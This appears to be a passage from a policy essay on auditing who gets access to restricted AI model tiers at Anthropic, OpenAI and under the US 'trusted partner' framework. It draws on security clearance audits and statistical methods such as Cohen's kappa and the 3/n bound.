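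Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets organisations hold the data themselves, entered public beta in late November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). It can still spot misuse spread across many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). A thief would have to break into each customer's systems separately. But a dishonest customer controls the evidence, so the automated warnings have to reach Anthropic before the customer can delete anything.

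This option is for organisations, so an independent researcher still has to let Anthropic keep the data, despite probably having no legal department and perhaps having the most to fear from exposure. The blind signatures that Friedman and Resnick proposed could at least hide the researcher's name from Anthropic, although the prompts might still reveal who wrote them.

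## How can the rules for promotion be audited?

Suppose Anthropic turns down a testing firm that applied for Red Team Access. The firm may have lacked a document that the rule requires. It may have had the document but drawn a stricter reviewer than its competitors did. Or the rule may be a poor one, because firms with the document misuse the model just as often as firms without it. An auditor has to look for each of these faults separately:

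1. Did the reviewers follow the rule?
2. Do they treat similar applicants alike?
3. Does the rule predict who will misuse the access?

Reviewers can follow the rules consistently and still fail to keep out attackers. If the rule were to admit every firm whose name began with a letter from A to M, reviewers could apply it perfectly and would exclude attackers only by luck.

### What to write down

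An auditor who arrives a year later depends on what the gatekeeper recorded at the time of each decision:

- The version of the rule. A customer on Anthropic's defensive tier who used a short-lived API key in November kept to the rule, but one who manages to use it in January, after the ban on keys takes effect, will not have.
- The evidence the reviewer saw. A note that someone "checked the certificate" doesn't help an auditor who suspects a forgery. Anthropic asks applicants for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If it saves the link and the date, someone else can repeat the check.
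- The reasons, above all when the reviewer approved someone despite a warning sign.
- The reviewer, and anyone who lobbied for the applicant, such as a salesperson with a contract to close.
- Any exception, with who asked for it, who agreed and when it ends.
- The holder's later conduct, including how closely anyone watched. "No incidents" means little for an account that nobody monitored.

To check whether reviewers followed the rule, an auditor needs to know which version applied, what evidence the reviewers had, what reasons they gave and what exceptions they made. To check whether decisions were consistent, the auditor also needs to know who made each one, since one reviewer may be much stricter than the rest. The auditor can tell whether the rule predicts misuse only from people's later conduct.

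Good records don't help if a rule is so vague that no decision could break it. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a reviewer could defend almost any decision on that ground. Anthropic's list of documents is easier to audit. An auditor could show that a firm got Red Team Access without the required evidence, but couldn't show that a refusal broke the rule, because Anthropic warns that having the evidence doesn't guarantee approval. HackerOne's signal is the easiest to check, since anyone who knows the outcomes of a hacker's reports can recalculate it.

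### Testing the reviewers

A gatekeeper can test consistency by giving some applications to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose each reviewer approves 180 of the same 200 applications, and they make the same decision on 176. Agreement of 88 percent sounds good, but two people who each approved 90 percent of applications at random would agree 82 percent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

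κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. The applicants have good reason to complain, because the second reviewer would have approved 12 of the 20 people the first refused.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most where reviewers approve nearly everyone. About 98 percent of contractors' clearance cases end favourably, and two adjudicators who approved cases at random at that rate, without reading the files, would agree about 96 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore include plenty of refusals and borderline cases in the sample, and report how often the second reviewer reversed each kind of decision.

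Inconsistent reviewing is unfair and also weakens security. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days. If each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of approving a weak application, an attacker who applies five times has a 67 percent chance of getting in. At Anthropic's target of two weeks per review, five attempts would take a little more than three months. A reviewer who can see the earlier refusals should be less likely to approve a weak application on a later attempt. An auditor can check how many approvals came on a later attempt, and whether the evidence had improved since the earlier refusals.

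Reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Planted applications can reveal such a bias. The gatekeeper's testers could submit two applications with identical evidence, one from a company whose name resembles a well-known firm's and one from an unknown company, and see whether reviewers treat them differently. They could also submit forged certificates to learn how many reviewers accept. A few such tests might have warned Amazon that its reviewers would accept a generic justification and another company's website. Someone senior has to authorise the tests, and the system should block any test account that reviewers approve before it can use the model.

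Planted applications test only the tricks that the testers think of, so an auditor also needs a random sample of real approvals and refusals. Only refused applicants complain, so a gatekeeper that reviews only complaints won't find mistaken approvals and will gradually become more lenient.

An auditor should be able to review every exception, because there should be few of them. Exceptions are also the decisions most likely to show pressure from a big customer or a friend of the boss. OpenAI gives a few individuals access to its offensive tier as exceptions, and Anthropic moved former Glasswing members into its most permissive tier without a new approval for current models. Both decisions may be sensible. An auditor would ask whether each company wrote down its reasons, and whether it would have approved the same people under the ordinary rule.

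### The applicants nobody let in

These tests can show that reviewers are careful and fair. Finding out whether the rule predicts misuse is much harder, because the gatekeeper never learns what refused applicants would have done with access. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have fled.

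A low rate of misuse among approved users doesn't show that a company's vetting works. If 0.2 percent of approved users misuse a model, and 0.2 percent of the people the company refused would also have misused it, the vetting achieved nothing. A company that has always required a certificate has no uncertified users to compare with the certified ones, and collecting more years of data under the same rule won't provide any.

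Differences between reviewers can fill part of the gap if the company assigns cases to them at random. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 14 of them later misuse the access. A lenient reviewer approves 8,000 of another 10,000, and 24 misuse it. If the lenient reviewer approves everyone the strict one would, plus some more, the extra 1,000 people account for the extra 10 misusers. Their misuse rate is 1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the people the strict reviewer approves, so the strict reviewer is turning away riskier applicants. No AI companies have published figures like these, and their restricted tiers are probably too small to produce them.

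Interim clearances partly avoid the problem because the full investigation continues whether or not the applicant gets one. The Defense Security Service could therefore report that its quick checks had stopped about two thirds of the people it finally rejected. It did not report how many people failed the quick checks and then passed the full investigation. DCSA should be able to count them, which would show how often the quick checks stop honest people. Even that count would measure the quick checks against the investigators' verdict, which is a substitute for knowing who would have leaked a secret.

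A bolder approach is to approve the clearly good applications, refuse the clearly bad ones and hold a lottery among the marginal ones for places in a low-harm tier. Because reviewers can't pick the applicants they like, the winners' conduct is a reasonable guide to how the whole marginal group would behave. The lottery also seems fair enough to the applicants, since reviewers saw no good reason to prefer one to another.

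The amount at risk in a lottery for access depends on how much damage each person can do. If 100 people win places, 2 percent of them are malicious and each can do at most $1,000 of damage, the lottery risks about $2,000. If one use of the model could do $10 million of damage, it risks at least $20 million. An agency would not use a lottery to decide who sees the names of its informants, because the potential harm is too great.

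The results would also be rough. If two of the 100 winners misused the access, the true rate for such applicants could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent. A patient attacker would behave well in the low-harm tier, so the lottery would mostly measure careless misuse. The lottery is worth trying in a programme with thousands of applicants and a harmless first tier, such as a defensive product whose users can't steer the model.

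### How little a clean record proves

A gatekeeper may point out that nobody it promoted has caused an incident. This is more reassuring if it has promoted many people.

If each grant has a chance *p* of leading to misuse, the chance of seeing no misuse in *n* grants is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. That value is the 95 percent upper bound on the misuse rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case of misuse more than 95 percent of the time. The bound is 1 percent after 300 grants without misuse and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

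That assumes the gatekeeper detects all misuse. If it detects only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*n*·*d*):

| Clean grants | All misuse detected | Half detected | A tenth detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The first row is about the size of Project Glasswing in June. Even if monitoring at a programme that size would catch all misuse and had found none, the evidence would still be compatible with 1.5 percent of members misusing the model, or three of the next 200 organisations. A clean record among any *n* members is compatible with three misusers among the next *n*, because 3/*n* multiplied by *n* is always three. Three misusers among the next 3,000 customers would probably do little harm with an email service, but they might do a great deal of damage with an exploit-writing model.

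Companies can estimate *d* by staging misuse on approved accounts and counting how often their monitors catch it. If the monitors caught 10 of 20 attempts, the estimate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 27 percent. The bound would then be nearly four times what it would be if the monitors caught all misuse. The 3/*n* rule also applies to planted applications. Reviewers who reject all 20 forgeries in a test might still approve as many as 14 percent of similar forgeries.

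Patient attackers make the calculation too optimistic, because a grant to someone still waiting for a better opportunity counts as clean. Jia Tan's would have counted as clean for more than a year. An auditor should leave out recent grants, or at least report how long each has lasted.

Comparing two rules takes even more data. A company would need about 4,700 people under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new requirement halves misuse from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Few restricted programmes are that big, so their auditors will have to rely partly on more common events, such as safeguards blocking an attempt to attack a target without permission.

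### What auditors found in the clearance system

Clearances are the easiest of these systems for an outsider to examine. SEAD 4 is public, so anyone can read the standard that adjudicators are supposed to apply. A contractor's employee who faces a final refusal gets a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The judge explains the decision in writing, and either side can appeal it to a board. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes the decisions without the applicants' names.

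An outsider can use published security clearance decisions to compare two people with similar debts and see why one kept a clearance and the other didn't. But these decisions cover only contested cases. When an adjudicator approves someone too easily, there is usually no hearing, and the public never sees the reasons. To find those mistakes, someone has to review the files of people who were approved.

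GAO has audited security clearances several times, and the older results were very poor. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (1999) reviewed 530 cases in which the Defense Department had granted a clearance. In 92 percent of them, investigators had failed to collect the required information in at least one of nine areas. In a 2006 audit of 50 investigations of contractors' employees, GAO found that 47 lacked required documentation. In 27 it also found at least one unresolved issue, such as possible foreign influence or unexplained affluence, the sign that might have exposed Aldrich Ames. Adjudicators had approved all 27 people for Top Secret access.

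For Top Secret clearances decided in July 2008, GAO estimated that 87 percent of about 3,500 investigative reports lacked required documents, most often proof of employment. It estimated that 22 percent of the adjudicators' own files were incomplete. The gaps in those files were more worrying, because about one in four approvals came with no record of why officials had accepted "significant derogatory information", according to The Washington Times (2009). Anna Eshoo, who chaired a House intelligence subcommittee, told the newspaper that the government was "basically operating on faith".

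These audits show that officials often broke their own rules about evidence and reasons, but not how many of the approvals were wrong. An employment record may be missing because the applicant lied or because the investigator didn't do the work, and GAO's findings don't include what the 27 people with unresolved issues later did. The samples also differ too much to tell whether the system improved between 1999 and 2009.

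The audits had some effect. GAO recommended in 2009 that the Defense Department measure how often its adjudicators' files met the rules, and later recorded that the department had done so. The Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most investigations, got a tool for assessing its reports but didn't show GAO how it had used it. In January 2018, GAO put the whole clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes, partly because the government lacked measures of the quality of investigations (GAO, 2025).

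There is less evidence on whether agencies make consistent decisions. Under the policy of reciprocity, an agency should normally accept a clearance granted by another. When an agency insists on reviewing the person again, its decision could be compared with the first, though the second review isn't blind. However, MeriTalk reports that GAO considers ODNI's data on these decisions unreliable. In a 2024 survey, 22 of 31 agencies also raised concerns about poor-quality and incomplete material.

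Even the figures on waiting times, which should be easy to get right, are unreliable. GAO's latest review found that 86 percent of the timeliness data from agencies was inaccurate, with a third off by more than 20 percent, according to the government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. GAO recommended that ODNI make sure agencies follow its guidance on reliable data. ODNI asked GAO to drop that part, saying that it has no traditional enforcement powers and that checking would take a lot of work. GAO replied that overseeing the quality and consistency of the process is the director's job, but GAO can't make an agency correct its data.

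### What the AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far less about what happens to applicants than about how to get access. Neither company's programme page gives the number of applications, approvals, refusals or revocations, and these counts don't seem to be published elsewhere. OpenAI announced that it was extending access to thousands of people, which gives a rough idea of how many it approves, but outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate without the number of applicants.

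Anthropic promises applicants an emailed decision or a request for more information, but doesn't promise reasons. Applicants can download a copy of their application, which would at least help an auditor confirm what the reviewer saw. Anthropic also keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access, the phrase that Longpre and colleagues objected to in promises to safety researchers. An independent reviewer could check each suspension afterwards, as with the safe harbour for testers.

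| | Published rule | Reasons for a refusal | Published counts | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final clearances for contractors | Detailed | Yes | Yes, often inaccurate | Judges and GAO |
| Non-public data under the DSA | Detailed | Required | Applications and approvals | Courts |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber tiers | Detailed at Anthropic, broad factors at OpenAI | Not promised | None on the programme pages | None that either company describes there |
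| US "trusted partners" for new AI models | None | Unknown | None | A lawsuit over the records |

The US government gives Anthropic a second opinion on applications for the company's most permissive tier. Because the government helps make these decisions, it can't also audit them independently.

The companies could publish yearly counts for each tier, split by type of applicant, with the number of refusals that reviewers later reversed. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures. The FBI has long published how many gun buyers it denies, and this hasn't made the checks easier to beat. A count of revocations would need some explanation, because a rise could mean more misuse or better monitoring, but it would be much more informative than no data.

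### The "trusted partner" list

The US government now helps decide who gets some AI models first, under rules that it won't release. Its role rests on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials were to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that it never defines a trusted partner or sets terms for when anyone else can use the model.

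On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners before anyone else (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Accounts of who chose them differ slightly. O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model. OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent the government a list of names. OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

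The White House finished a fuller framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

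Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything in the first batch of 132 pages except the names of two colleagues who had taken part. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused in a letter of 30 October to release any of the records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

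The government did have to provide an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the contents. The index lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from 24 May. The government cites this draft as the record that covers its legal authority.
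- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

The earliest message came the day before OpenAI's limited launch. The description supports O'Brien's account that the government cleared the partners. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists and that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

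Outsiders can't answer any of the three audit questions about this list. They haven't read the rule, so they can't check whether officials followed it or treated two similar companies alike. Companies that want to join can't check either, although The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) adds that it's unclear which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments, which became a practical question in the September dispute over AISI.

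Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which warns that an administration could secretly give its own party's national committee early access and deny it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. When officials send their decisions by secret email, outsiders can't tell whether they are playing favourites, so the list needs an audit even if every decision so far has been honest.

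### Can an auditor keep a secret?

The administration has some good arguments for secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test for a covered model could train one to score just below the threshold. Criminals could use a list of organisations with early access to choose whose keys to steal. Applicants can also game published rules, as they do on Wikipedia.

These arguments apply to some parts of a rule much more than others. An applicant who reads that investigators will check criminal records still can't change the records, and SEAD 4 has been public since 2017 without making clearances pointless. Gaming is a bigger danger when the applicant supplies the evidence, or when the rule sets a number that an attacker can easily reach. The names of GPT-5.6 Sol's first partners are less sensitive now that the public can use the model. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the government's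 legal authority, or how many applicants it turned down.

An outside auditor can still review the information that has to stay secret. GAO's staff read clearance files that include details of people's debts, affairs and foreign relatives, and publish their findings as percentages. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be independently audited in the same way. For an access programme, the auditor could use a secure environment like the one European law prescribes for researchers, so that a security firm's prompts never leave the AI company's control.

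The auditor must be free to choose which files to review. If the company picks the sample or hires the auditor, it can leave out approvals it regrets or replace an auditor who finds too much. A regulator or a group of companies could appoint the auditor instead, and require it to publish the counts, the error rates and any requests for files that the company refused. Someone also needs the power to suspend promotions to a tier until the gatekeeper fixes its reviews. Without that power, an auditor of AI access could end up like GAO, which first reported incomplete clearance investigations in the 1990s and was still asking for reliable data in 2025.
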